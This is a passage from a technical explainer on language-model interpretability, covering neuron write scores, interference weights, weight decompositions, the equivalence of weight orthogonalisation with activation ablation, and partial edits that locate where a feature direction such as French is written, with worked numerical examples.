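Next they averaged each neuron's and head's contribution along its own layer's direction, then ranked the neurons and heads with positive averages separately. They used weight orthogonalisation to remove the token-level direction from the top quarter of these neurons and the sequence-level direction from all of these heads, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Because each layer has its own pair of directions, the edit reduces the two signals but does not remove them completely from the residual stream.

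Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy on the altered problems rose from 53.7% to 65.5%, and accuracy on the originals rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. No other editing or steering method in the main comparison exceeded 60.1% on the altered problems. The gains were uneven, and one Llama model's accuracy on the original problems of one benchmark fell from 73.5% to 71.3%.

The token-level edit reduced the share of answers that repeated wording from the irrelevant condition by 77.5%, compared with 0.6% for the sequence-level edit. Projecting the token-level directions onto the vocabulary gave words such as "also", "given" and "additionally", which fits a tendency to work every stated condition into the solution. The sequence-level directions gave mostly noise, but editing them still shortened the models' answers, so a direction can affect behaviour without having a readable projection onto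 the vocabulary.

These results are good evidence that the edits work, but weaker evidence that the ranking finds the right components. The edits covered every head with a positive average, so the order of the heads made no difference. The score is also an average contribution rather than a difference between two conditions, so a neuron like C would rank high. Editing an equal number of low-scoring neurons along the same direction would test the ranking more directly.

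### What single neurons write

A write score is most useful if a neuron's value vector represents one concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers had long doubted that neurons represent single concepts, because the texts that activate a neuron often have nothing obvious in common. Shone and Dunlap instead examined what neurons add to the residual stream.

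Inferring what a neuron writes from the inputs on which it is active can be misleading. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron promotes "John" through negative activations, so its value vector points away from "John", and a search for large positive write scores would miss it.

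Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If a direction's meaning changed completely every few layers, comparing a single r with the value vectors of all layers, or removing it from all of them, would make little sense.

The 1% figure concerns what a neuron writes at one moment, so it doesn't rule out a neuron that writes one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire reached a similar but slightly more qualified conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Most neurons in the Qwen model they studied had either a single function or one that far outweighed the others, but some had several with no clearly dominant one.

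In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. They found that steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This is a strong result for vectors that need no labelled data or training, given how widely trained vectors varied in *AXBENCH*. It also means that one can find a feature direction by looking for a neuron that already writes it.

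Steering with a neuron's vector shows what later layers do with that vector, but the neuron itself may never be active enough to have the same effect. The *Neuron Persona Library* steered Qwen3-8B along each neuron's output vector, in both directions, and asked the model who it was. The steering vectors were 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, far more than one neuron normally adds. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (about 4%) identified the model as someone or something other than an AI. Steering with one layer 7 neuron produced a reply that identified the model as a smallpox virus. This doesn't establish that the neuron's function is to represent smallpox, or that editing it would remove anything related to smallpox from the model.

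A short list of neurons may also miss most of the signal. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed for each token grows with model size. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover all of a model's predictions, and French alone may need far fewer neurons. Still, the top 20 neurons might account for most of a French direction in a small model and only a small part of it in a large one, so a researcher should report how much of the total the list covers.

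### Interference weights

The most serious objection to reading weights is that, because of superposition, a large projection may not reflect a useful connection. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120° apart. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. The −0.5 comes only from fitting three vectors into a plane, but someone who computed these products would conclude that each feature suppresses the other two. Interpretability researchers call such connections interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, explains the idea.

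Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, were the first to identify a particular interference weight in a trained transformer and measure its harm. Their model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, 4,096 possible tokens and no layer normalisation, so the direct effect of one part on another is a fixed product of matrices. They call these products virtual weights. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse model trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using more interpretable features. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

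They gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in the prediction loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight w that connects a source to an output token j,

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the source's activation, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over text. If pⱼ is almost zero whenever the source is active, the weight has almost no effect, however large w is.

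The paper's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweighed it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place.

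A feature that responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, had a similar problem, because its largest output weights favoured tokens in Arabic script. A researcher who named the feature's output direction after its strongest vocabulary projections would have named it wrongly. For a Chinese feature, however, the largest weights did favour pieces of Chinese characters. Researchers therefore can't tell from the size of a projection alone whether it is a good guide to what the feature represents.

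Read scores for a feature's direct inputs can also mislead because they leave out what the feature receives through attention. One feature was active on line breaks in blocks of program code. Its largest positive direct inputs came from positions in the text, so it appeared to be counting. But attention delivered nearly the opposite position signal, and the two added up to roughly a constant. Line breaks had only a weak positive weight, and spaces had the strongest negative ones. The feature activated mainly because of attention to earlier code, and the negative weights kept it from activating on spaces.

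Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at every level. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each of the six types of connection the strongest helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were still mixed. About half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Counting only the weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a very small model.

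A write score is a virtual weight between a neuron and the supposed feature r, so all this applies to it. Weighting by activations solves part of the problem, because it gives a low score to a neuron that is never active when r matters. But it doesn't help with the token "IN", which occurs very often and pushes towards "utions" each time. Nor does it help when a neuron writes French into the stream on French texts but other components outweigh it or later layers don't use what it writes.

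In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the classic evidence for superposition was misread, and that faults in the architecture of an early image model explain much of it. If he is right, interference should be less common than the theory predicts, at least among neurons. But the "utions" example doesn't depend on whether neurons or learned features are the right units, because it connects one token to another through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The study doesn't establish how much interference occurs in a model with thousands of dimensions, and Turner and colleagues warn that their measures require too much computation to apply to frontier models.

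### Splitting weights into parts that read and write

One response to these problems is to look for better units than neurons and heads. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split a weight matrix W into thousands of simple parts. Part c reads along one direction, k_c, and writes along another, u_c, and a gate g_c decides whether it is on at a given token. The output of W is then approximately

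Wx ≈ Σ_c g_c (k_c · x) u_c

A matrix can be split in this form in infinitely many ways, and the weights alone do not determine which to use. The method chooses a split using activations. It trains a sparse dictionary of features, much like an SAE, and ties each part to one feature, so that the part is on exactly when the feature is active. It trains the features to reconstruct the activations and the parts to reproduce the output of W.

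Cao and colleagues multiply two factors to find which parts pass information to each other. One is the dot product u₁ · k₂, which measures how well the direction part 1 writes matches the direction part 2 reads. The other is the average amount part 1 writes when part 2 is on. Two parts with matching directions score zero if they are never on together, which removes the most obvious kind of interference.

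The method was tested on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen3-8B. For an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a language model was shown four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active. It picked out the fifth text 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the rate of guessing, for an earlier decomposition method. The method also recovered known steps in how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to detect that John appears twice.

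A decomposition could make weight orthogonalisation more selective. Removing r from a head's whole output block affects all the functions mixed in that block, but with a decomposition one could remove r only from the parts that write French. However, the results cover single matrices, and the parts only approximate the originals. Turner and colleagues expect such decompositions to have interference weights of their own. The interaction score also would not detect a contribution that other components outweigh. Cao and colleagues use their scores to rank candidate connections, then check selected ones by intervening on the model.

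### From candidates to causes

Every score in this family should be treated that way. Some evidence suggests that the scores are good for finding candidates. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Even if that prediction is reliable, it concerns the effect of adding the feature and doesn't identify which components write it on ordinary text.

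Write scores can also miss causes. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 detects accented letters and writes along a direction q that is perpendicular to r, the French direction. A neuron in layer 10 reads q and writes along r. The layer 3 neuron has a write score of zero for r, but switching it off would remove the French signal. Removing r from its value vector would change nothing, so a partial edit would miss it too. Both the scores and the edit can identify the layer 10 neuron, which adds the French signal to the stream.

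Redundancy causes the reverse error. If two heads each write enough French for later layers to respond fully, both have high scores, but removing either one alone doesn't change the model's behaviour. A researcher would have to remove both to see that the model needs what they write. No score computed for one component at a time can detect this, because it depends on how later layers respond to the heads' combined output. To claim that a component causes the model to continue in French, a researcher has to change that component and run the model.

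## Making the edit, and when it equals ablating activations

The change itself takes one subtraction per matrix. Any column w of a writing matrix W splits into a part along the feature direction r and a part perpendicular to it:

w = (rᵀw) r + (w − (rᵀw) r)

The edit keeps the second part and drops the first. For r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w = (1, 2, 3), the write score rᵀw is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the part along r is (1.32, 1.76, 0) and the edited column is (−0.32, 0.24, 3). Its dot product with r is −0.192 + 0.192 = 0. Doing the same to all columns at once gives

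W′ = W − r rᵀW

Multiplying by rᵀ confirms that nothing remains along r: rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr) rᵀW = 0, since rᵀr = 1.

That last step requires r to have length 1. A raw difference in means such as (3, 4, 0) points the same way as r but has length 5. Using it without rescaling subtracts 25 times the correct amount, which leaves each column with −24 times its original component along r.

### Biases, subspaces and strength

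An output bias b needs its own edit, b′ = b − r rᵀb. Otherwise, the component still writes a constant amount along r. Biases on queries, keys, values and MLP inputs can stay as they are, because they affect the residual stream only through an output matrix.

The formula for removing several directions, W′ = W − QQᵀW, requires the columns of Q to be perpendicular. Suppose someone removes (1, 0, 0) and then (0.6, 0.8, 0), which are not perpendicular, from the column (1, 2, 3). The first removal leaves (0, 2, 3). The second leaves (−0.96, 0.72, 3), which has a component of −0.96 along the first direction, almost as large as the original 1. The correct result is (0, 0, 3), because the two directions span the first two coordinates.

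A strength α turns the edit into a dial:

W′ = W − α r rᵀW

This multiplies the component along r by 1 − α. At α = 0.5 that component is halved, and the column (1, 2, 3) becomes (0.34, 1.12, 3). At α = 2 the component changes sign, and at α = 6 it becomes −5 times its original value. Only α = 1 is weight orthogonalisation, because it removes the component entirely. Larger values reverse the component, so they test a different intervention.

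Given the multi-purpose vector that Hewitt trained, a result at α = 6 may not be just a stronger version of the result at α = 1.

### Why a full edit equals ablation

Suppose a researcher runs the original model and ablates r from the residual stream after every write: after the embedding, after each attention part and after each MLP, at every token position. Write P = I − r rᵀ for the operation of removing r. If e is the token's embedding, the ablated stream follows

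x₀ = P e, and then x_next = P(x + W h)

where W is the output matrix of the next component and h is whatever that component feeds into it. In the model with edited weights, the stream follows

y₀ = P e, and then y_next = y + P W h

The two streams start out equal. Assume they are equal at every position just before some component writes. The component then reads the same input and computes the same h in both runs. In the ablated run, P(x + W h) = P x + P W h, and P x = x because the previous ablation removed r from x. So x_next = x + P W h = y_next. The same argument applies to every later write through the last layer, so the two models give every next token the same probability.

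In the toy example, the embedding (2, 1, 4) becomes (0.8, −0.6, 4) in both runs, and a neuron with the value vector (1, 2, 3) then has an activation of 2. In the ablated run, the neuron writes (2, 4, 6), which gives (2.8, 3.4, 10), and removing the component of 4.4 along r leaves (0.16, −0.12, 10). In the edited model, the neuron writes 2 × (−0.32, 0.24, 3), which gives (0.16, −0.12, 10) directly.

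Arditi and colleagues prove the step for a single matrix and leave layer normalisation out of their description of the transformer. This omission is harmless in most current models because they apply normalisation to a component's input. Normalisation is therefore part of the calculation of h, and the proof holds however the component calculates h.

The proof requires ablation after every write. A common shortcut is to ablate only once per layer, after the MLP. The MLP can then still read what the same layer's attention has just written along r, so the results will differ from those of the edited model.

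The proof also requires α = 1, because it relies on repeated removal having the same effect as a single removal, which isn't true of partial removal. Suppose three model components each write 8 along r. At α = 0.5, the edited weights write 4 each, so the stream ends with 12 along r. Halving the stream's component along r after every write instead gives 4, then 6, then 7, because the first contribution is halved three times and the second twice.

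It follows that a full edit says nothing about cause and effect that ablating the activations wouldn't have shown. If the edited model no longer continues French text in French, the ablated model would have failed in exactly the same way, and reporting the two as separate pieces of evidence counts one experiment twice. (They do part ways once someone adds r back by steering, because continuing ablation deletes the added vector.)

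Editing only some of the components provides new information. If only the attention heads in layers 10 to 15 lose r, the stream still carries the French that other components write, and the outcome shows how much the model depended on those heads. This doesn't require editing weights either, because removing r from a head's output just before the head adds it to the stream has the same effect as editing the head's output block. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this selectivity in *Steer2Edit*, which turns steering vectors into edits of individual components. They argue that steering the whole model often damages its other abilities because a small and varied set of components governs many behaviours.

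### The edit as steering

Multiplying the edited matrix by its input h gives

W′h = W h − (v · h) r, with v = Wᵀr

The vector v is the list of write scores. The edited component produces its original output and then adds a multiple of −r, which is steering. Ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token, whereas here the amount is v · h, which is how much the original component would write along r. It is negative when the component would write in the opposite direction. For an MLP layer, h is the list of neuron activations, so the amount is linear in the activations but not in the residual stream, because the neurons are nonlinear.

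By contrast, *WAQS*, a steering method from October 2026, groups edits that add or remove a single direction together as static and independent of the input. That is accurate for the matrix, which never changes, and for a bias that adds a fixed vector, but not for removing a direction, because the size of the change to the activation varies from token to token. The method's contribution is to let the direction of the change vary too. It starts from a quadratic probe, a detector whose score includes squares and products of coordinates, and moves each activation x along the gradient of that score. The gradient is a matrix times x plus a constant, so the operation still folds into the weights. Ablation is the simplest case of such a map. The score −½(rᵀx)² has the gradient −r rᵀx, and one full step along it removes the component of x along r.

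Conversely, any change of the form u vᵀ to an output matrix is equivalent to steering along u with strength v · h, however it was found. This equivalence settled most of an argument about a much-discussed edit in November 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by changing its weights, without gradients or a training loop. When Qwen reasons before answering, it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

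Others used the released logs to reconstruct what Astra did. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. Astra ran the model on all eight texts and took the difference in means as a loop direction u. It then applied W − α u uᵀW to the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19, trying several strengths α on fresh batches of training problems.

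| Edit in layers 15 and 19 | Component along u multiplied by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 0 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | −1 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | −2 | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | −5 | 55% |
| Random direction | – | 12.5% |

Weight orthogonalisation of two MLP layers (second row) gives about half of the total gain. The random direction did almost nothing, so the effect depends on u rather than on any disturbance to these layers. Each row used a new batch of problems, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise.

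Astra kept the version with α = 6, applied to the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote most along u on looping text. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, recovered the same formula from the published weights. A single direction accounts for all but 0.2–0.3% of the change in each layer, and the two layers' directions are nearly parallel, ignoring sign (cosine 0.85). Syed also confirmed that the edit's effect depends on the input, as the algebra predicts. The selected neurons wrote more along u on looping text than on text where the model finished, by 56% in layer 15 and 42% in layer 19. Flipping their contribution therefore has the largest effect when the model is looping. The flip lowered the cosine between the residual stream and u from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15.

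Takehi and colleagues present the result as a model natively editing weights. ZhiW disagrees and argues that Astra behaved like a clever researcher applying known steering techniques. The identity above supports ZhiW's view that the edit is a form of steering, with v · h as the steering strength. The edit can't show how much skill in reading weights Astra needed, because the recipe uses the model's activations to find u and trial runs to set α.

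When the edit is written as u vᵀ, u and v can be changed separately. ZhiW's group kept the direction u and trained a "sensing vector" in place of v, which improved the edit further. Barry kept Astra's direction and chose v by linear programming, requiring a strong push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. With only 8 neurons per layer, this scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. The success of Astra's edit is therefore poor evidence that its 64 neurons cause the loops, because other choices of v in the same layers push the stream away from u just as well. At α = 6, the edit also adds a new signal to the neurons' output as well as removing the old one. The result at α = 1 is more direct evidence of what the two layers normally do.

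Most of the gain in mathematics comes from the model reaching its limit of 32,768 tokens less often. The unedited model reached it on 93% of MATH-500 answers, and the edit reduced this to 33.1%. Syed found that the unedited model already scores 41.0% with its thinking mode turned off. Barry notes that Astra couldn't meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The edit also raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 21.0% to 62.3%.

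Syed's own edit shows the opposite extreme, a weight change that acts like steering at constant strength. He used gradients to find which weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B most affected its tendency to finish, and training concentrated on a few channels in the first three layers whose activations barely vary. One had a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067. If h hardly changes, neither does v · h, so editing the column behind such a channel adds nearly the same vector at every token. The model has no bias terms, so the edit in effect gives it one. To check this, Syed trained only four of these columns, then replaced them with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the fixed vectors scored 45.8%, the trained columns 42.7% and the unedited model 11.5%. The vectors didn't reproduce every effect of the trained columns, as the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems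 with the vectors and 69 with the columns.

### Where the equality fails

The proof assumed one direction, one stream, and no operation between the output matrix and the stream. Real models and experiments violate each of these assumptions.

If each layer has its own direction, editing the weights is no longer equivalent to ablating the activations. Ablating layer 11's direction, r₁₁, after that layer also removes what earlier components wrote along it. To match this, layer 11 would also have to subtract r₁₁ r₁₁ᵀx, where x is the residual stream entering the layer, but no output matrix takes x as its input. For the same reason, the two methods differ when a single direction is ablated at only one layer. Removing every direction from every matrix that writes to the stream does keep them all out, but it is a stronger intervention than the original ablation because it also removes r₁₁ from the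 stream at layer 5.

Normalisation causes trouble when it sits between the output matrix and the stream. The Gemma team at Google (2024), in *Gemma 2*, describe a model that normalises both the input and the output of every attention and MLP part. If o = W h is a component's output, the stream receives

D o / s(o)

where s(o) is the root mean square of the entries of o, and D is a diagonal matrix of learned gains, one per coordinate. Both factors matter.

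The gains can bring r back. If they are 1, 2 and 1, the edited column (−0.32, 0.24, 3) turns into (−0.32, 0.48, 3), whose dot product with r is 0.192. The edit has to remove r as it will look after the gains have acted:

W′ = W − D⁻¹ r rᵀD W

Multiplying by D gives D W′ = D W − r rᵀD W, which has no component along r. This works as long as no gain is zero.

No such repair exists for the scale. Even with all gains equal to 1, shortening the output makes s(o) smaller, so dividing by s(o) makes the remaining components larger. An output of (1, 2, 3) has length 3.74 and its edited version has length 3.03, so after normalisation the edited version is 24% larger in every direction perpendicular to r. Ablating r after the normalisation leaves those directions unchanged. The factor depends on how much of the output lies along r for each input, so a fixed change to W can't cancel it. Exact equality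 requires leaving W unchanged and replacing D with the full matrix (I − r rᵀ)D, which means changing the model's code.

The original transformer and BERT normalise the residual stream after each addition. The normalisation gains rescale each coordinate of the stream, so they can recreate a component along r even when no embedding, attention layer or MLP writes one.

Tied embeddings are easier to handle. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended a single matrix E for both the embedding and the unembedding, and many small models follow this. With one row of E per token, the edit is E′ = E − E r rᵀ. It also changes the output scores by −E r (rᵀx), where x is the final normalised activation. After a full edit this change is close to zero, because the stream has no component along r and only the gains of the final normalisation can reintroduce a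 small one. After an edit of the embedding alone, the change may be large. Other components still write French into the stream, but the unembedding can no longer read it, so the researcher would wrongly attribute the effect to the embedding. Making a separate copy of E for the unembedding before the edit avoids this.

*IWIBench* (2026), a test of how well language models edit weights without gradients, shows how much influence a tied embedding matrix has over the output. All 273 of Astra's successful edits were to such a matrix. In one task, Astra suppressed the words "doctor" and "teacher", found that this worked for only one capitalisation, and then edited the rows for the other forms too. In a tied matrix, the model also uses each of those rows as the word's input vector.

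Some newer designs have several residual streams. In *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), each component reads a weighted mixture of parallel streams and writes its output to all of them, with a different weight for each. The streams also mix with one another. These weights multiply whole vectors, and a weighted sum of vectors perpendicular to r is also perpendicular to r. A full edit therefore still equals ablating r from every stream. It can't reproduce ablation in only one stream, because each component writes the same output vector to all of them.

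Finally, the edit has to cover any other matrix that writes to the stream, because a single unedited one can still add a component along r. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer, every expert has its own output matrix. In a model that accepts images, the layer that converts image features into token vectors also writes to the stream.

### Zero and the usual value

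Ablation and weight orthogonalisation both set the coordinate rᵀx to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. Suppose the coordinate averages 4 on English text and 9 on French text. Setting it to zero removes the difference between the languages, as intended, but also puts it almost as far below the English average as the French average is above it. If ordinary text never produces such values, later layers had no training on them, and the model may fail for a reason unrelated to French.

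Removing r has a second effect, through normalisation. If the stream has length 10 and a component of 6 along r, removing that component leaves a length of 8. The next model component normalises the stream before reading it, so every other feature is 25% stronger in its input than it would have been. The increase is the same in the ablated and edited models, so comparing them won't reveal it.

Mean ablation sets the coordinate to its average value c instead:

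x′ = x − r (rᵀx − c)

A weight edit can also set the stream's component along r to a fixed value c. After removing r from every writing matrix, the researcher adds c r to each token's embedding, using an untied copy if the embedding and unembedding share weights. The component is then exactly c at every depth. If its usual value changes from layer to layer, as it often does, each layer's output bias can supply the change, though some models need biases added first. Comparing an edit that sets the component to zero with one that sets it to the overall average is informative because both erase the same distinction. If the model loses its French at zero but keeps it at the average, the damage came from the unusual value.

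Projecting the ordinary mean activation out of a difference in means, as described earlier, reduces the problem. It makes r perpendicular to the ordinary mean, so the usual value of the coordinate is zero at the layer where the researcher fitted the direction, though it may not be zero at other layers.

LEACE, the erasure method of Belrose and colleagues, also preserves the mean, but differs in how it measures the amount to remove. For a concept with two classes, such as French and English, and a difference in means r, it computes

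x′ = x − r · vᵀ(x − μ) / (vᵀr), with v = Σ⁻¹r

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The formula subtracts only the deviation from the average, so the average activation stays where it was. It measures that deviation along v instead of r, which discounts directions that vary a lot for other reasons. If the activations vary equally in all directions, v is parallel to r and LEACE reduces to mean ablation. Weight orthogonalisation is cruder, but it needs neither μ nor Σ, whose values differ at every layer. A separately fitted LEACE map for each layer runs into the same obstacle as a separate direction for each layer, and doesn't fold exactly into the writing matrices.

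### Checking an implementation

A full edit should equal ablation, so a researcher can test the code for one against the code for the other. The most common mistakes produce no error message. PyTorch's linear layers store an output matrix W with one row for each dimension of the stream, so the edit is W − r(rᵀW). An embedding E has one row per token, so the edit is E − (E r)rᵀ. Many attention output matrices are square, so using the embedding's formula on them runs without an error but removes r from the matrix's input instead of its output.

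The first test is to compute the cosine between r and every column of each edited matrix. In exact arithmetic, every cosine would be zero. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding leaves cosines of around 0.00003 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. That is several hundred times smaller than the 0.016 typical of unrelated directions. Applying the edit a second time should also change nothing beyond rounding. If it changes more than that, r probably doesn't have length 1.

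The second test runs the edited model on a few texts and records rᵀx divided by the length of x, after the embedding and after every attention and MLP part. The fault is probably at the first place where this ratio exceeds rounding error. If that is right after the embedding, it suggests that a positional matrix was left unedited or that a matrix was edited in the wrong orientation. A value that is the same for every token suggests that a bias was left unedited.

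The last test compares the edited model's output scores with those of the original model with r ablated after every write. Both should run in double precision, because the two calculations round differently, and in bfloat16 the differences can look like a real disagreement. In double precision, the differences should be far below one millionth. Two more comparisons check that the test isn't passing for the wrong reason. The edited model's scores should differ from those of the untouched model, because the scores would also match if neither the edit nor the ablation had any effect. And if the researcher restores one original matrix that writes along r, the agreement should disappear.

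## Editing only some components to find where a direction is written

A full edit removes r from every component at once, so it can't show which heads or neurons write it. Partial orthogonalisation edits only some components. An edited head or neuron still writes the part of its output perpendicular to r, so the edit disturbs the model less than switching the component off.

### Editing one component, all but one, or a growing set

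The simplest experiment is to edit a single component. If the model then stops continuing French text in French, the other components can't sustain the behaviour without what this one writes along r. If the model still continues in French, the component may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or the others may write enough along r without it.

The reverse is to edit every component except one. If the model still produces French, what that component writes along r is enough by itself. If the model stops producing French, either the component writes too little along r, or it writes along r only when other components have done so first.

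In a cumulative design, a researcher edits components one after another, usually from the highest write score down, and tests the model after each step. The researcher can also start from the full edit and restore the original weights in the same order, to see how few components bring the behaviour back. Restoring the behaviour can take far fewer components than stopping it. A coarser version edits whole ranges of layers, as in the backdoor experiments of the next section.

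Suppose that on French text head A writes 2.0 along r, head B writes 1.5 and neuron C writes −0.5, and that the model continues in French whenever the total exceeds 0.8.

| Components left unedited | Total along r | Continues in French? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3.0 | yes |
| B and C | 1.0 | yes |
| A and C | 1.5 | yes |
| A and B | 3.5 | yes |
| A only | 2.0 | yes |
| B only | 1.5 | yes |
| C only | −0.5 | no |
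| none | 0 | no |

If a researcher edited only one component at a time, none of the three would seem to matter. The all-but-one edits show that A and B do matter, because either one alone keeps the model writing French. In the cumulative design, French stops at the second edit, when B is edited after A, but it would stop at A if B were edited first, so the result doesn't show that B matters more. Averaging over all six possible orders gives A and B half the credit each and C none, although A writes more than B. (In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value.) With 30 components there are over a billion subsets, so in practice a researcher tries a few orders and reports the whole set that stopped the behaviour, not just the last member added.

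A yes-or-no test also loses information. Editing A cuts the total from 3.0 to 1.0, which may noticeably lower the probability of French words even if the most likely word is still French.

Editing one component and editing all but one can appear to give contradictory results when some components write negatively along the direction. Suppose the threshold were 1.2. Editing only A would leave 1.0 and stop the French, which suggests that B is not enough to produce it. Editing everything except B would leave 1.5, which is above the threshold. The results differ because neuron C subtracts 0.5 whenever it is unedited. An all-but-one edit removes negative contributions as well as the other positive ones, so it can overstate a component's effect in the ordinary model.

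The example also assumes that each component writes the same amount whatever happens to the others. Suppose instead that B reads r from the stream and writes 1.5 only if A has already written it. Editing A then stops the French, because B writes nothing either, but editing B doesn't. From this pattern, the researcher can infer that A is the source and B is an amplifier, and can confirm it by measuring what each unedited component writes along r before and after the edit, which takes one dot product per component.

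### When removing a few writers collapses a behaviour

Continuing in French is a conditional behaviour, since the language model should do it after French text but not after English text. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) analyses what happens to such a behaviour when an edit removes some of the components that contribute to it. His model adds the components' contributions to a fixed remainder and computes a score s from the sum. In this example, the language model writes French if s is positive and English if s is negative.

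Take a French text and a matching English one. Let s̄ be the midpoint of their two scores, q the average amount that the edit removes from them, and c the difference between the scores that the unedited parts still produce. The scores after the edit are then exactly

French text: s̄ − q + c/2

English text: s̄ − q − c/2

The model treats the two texts alike when |c|/2 is smaller than |s̄ − q|, and the sign of s̄ − q determines which language it writes. Khemais's main theorem covers the case where c and q are both zero, so that both scores are at the midpoint.

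For example, suppose two heads contribute 3 and 2.5 on the French text and 0 and 0.5 on the English one. The score is the sum of the contributions minus 2, and the model writes French when it is positive. The scores are 3.5 and −1.5. Zeroing the first head's contribution changes them to 0.5 and −1.5, so the model still tells the languages apart, even though that head supplied three fifths of the difference between the scores. Zeroing both contributions gives −2 for each text, so the model always writes English. Replacing both with their averages over the two texts gives +1 for each, so the model always writes French. Zeroing and mean ablation can therefore erase the same distinction but cause opposite failures, so the researcher should also record what the edited model does on the English texts.

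This reversal occurs in trained networks. Khemais trained small four-layer transformers to look up the value that goes with a key. A marker indicated whether the token was the key itself or a coded version that the network had to decode first. After an edit to a single attention head, one network decoded 93% of plain keys as if they were coded, and it still answered 96.3% of coded keys correctly. When the MLP in the same layer was also edited, the network did the opposite. It treated 97.7% of coded keys as plain and answered 99.7% of plain keys correctly. This larger edit removed 6.3 from the scores on average, more than the midpoint of 4.2. A researcher who tested only coded keys would have dismissed the head and concluded that the MLP did the decoding.

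The MLP edits in these experiments orthogonalise the weights against a small subspace. The head edits instead remove directions from the input of the head's output matrix, which deletes whatever the head would have written in response to them. The identities apply to both kinds of edit because each deletes a term from the sum.

Additive predictions hold exactly only if the outputs of the unedited components stay the same. An MLP reads what the attention heads in its own layer have written, so editing a head usually changes the MLP's output too. Across 39 edits in five networks, Khemais measured the gap between the additive prediction and the edited network's scores. The larger the gap, the less often the prediction matched the network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 edits failed on the other 25, so the theory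 is more useful for explaining an edit's result than for guaranteeing it in advance.

Activation patching and weight edits can disagree because patching changes the score by the difference between a component's contributions on two texts, while an edit removes its contribution on one text. Suppose each of two heads contributes −0.5 on an English text and 1 on a French one, and the English text's score is −1. Copying either head's French activation into the English run raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and switches the output to French. Editing either head raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the output stays English. The edit has a smaller effect even though no other component compensates for it.

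### Studies that edit chosen parts

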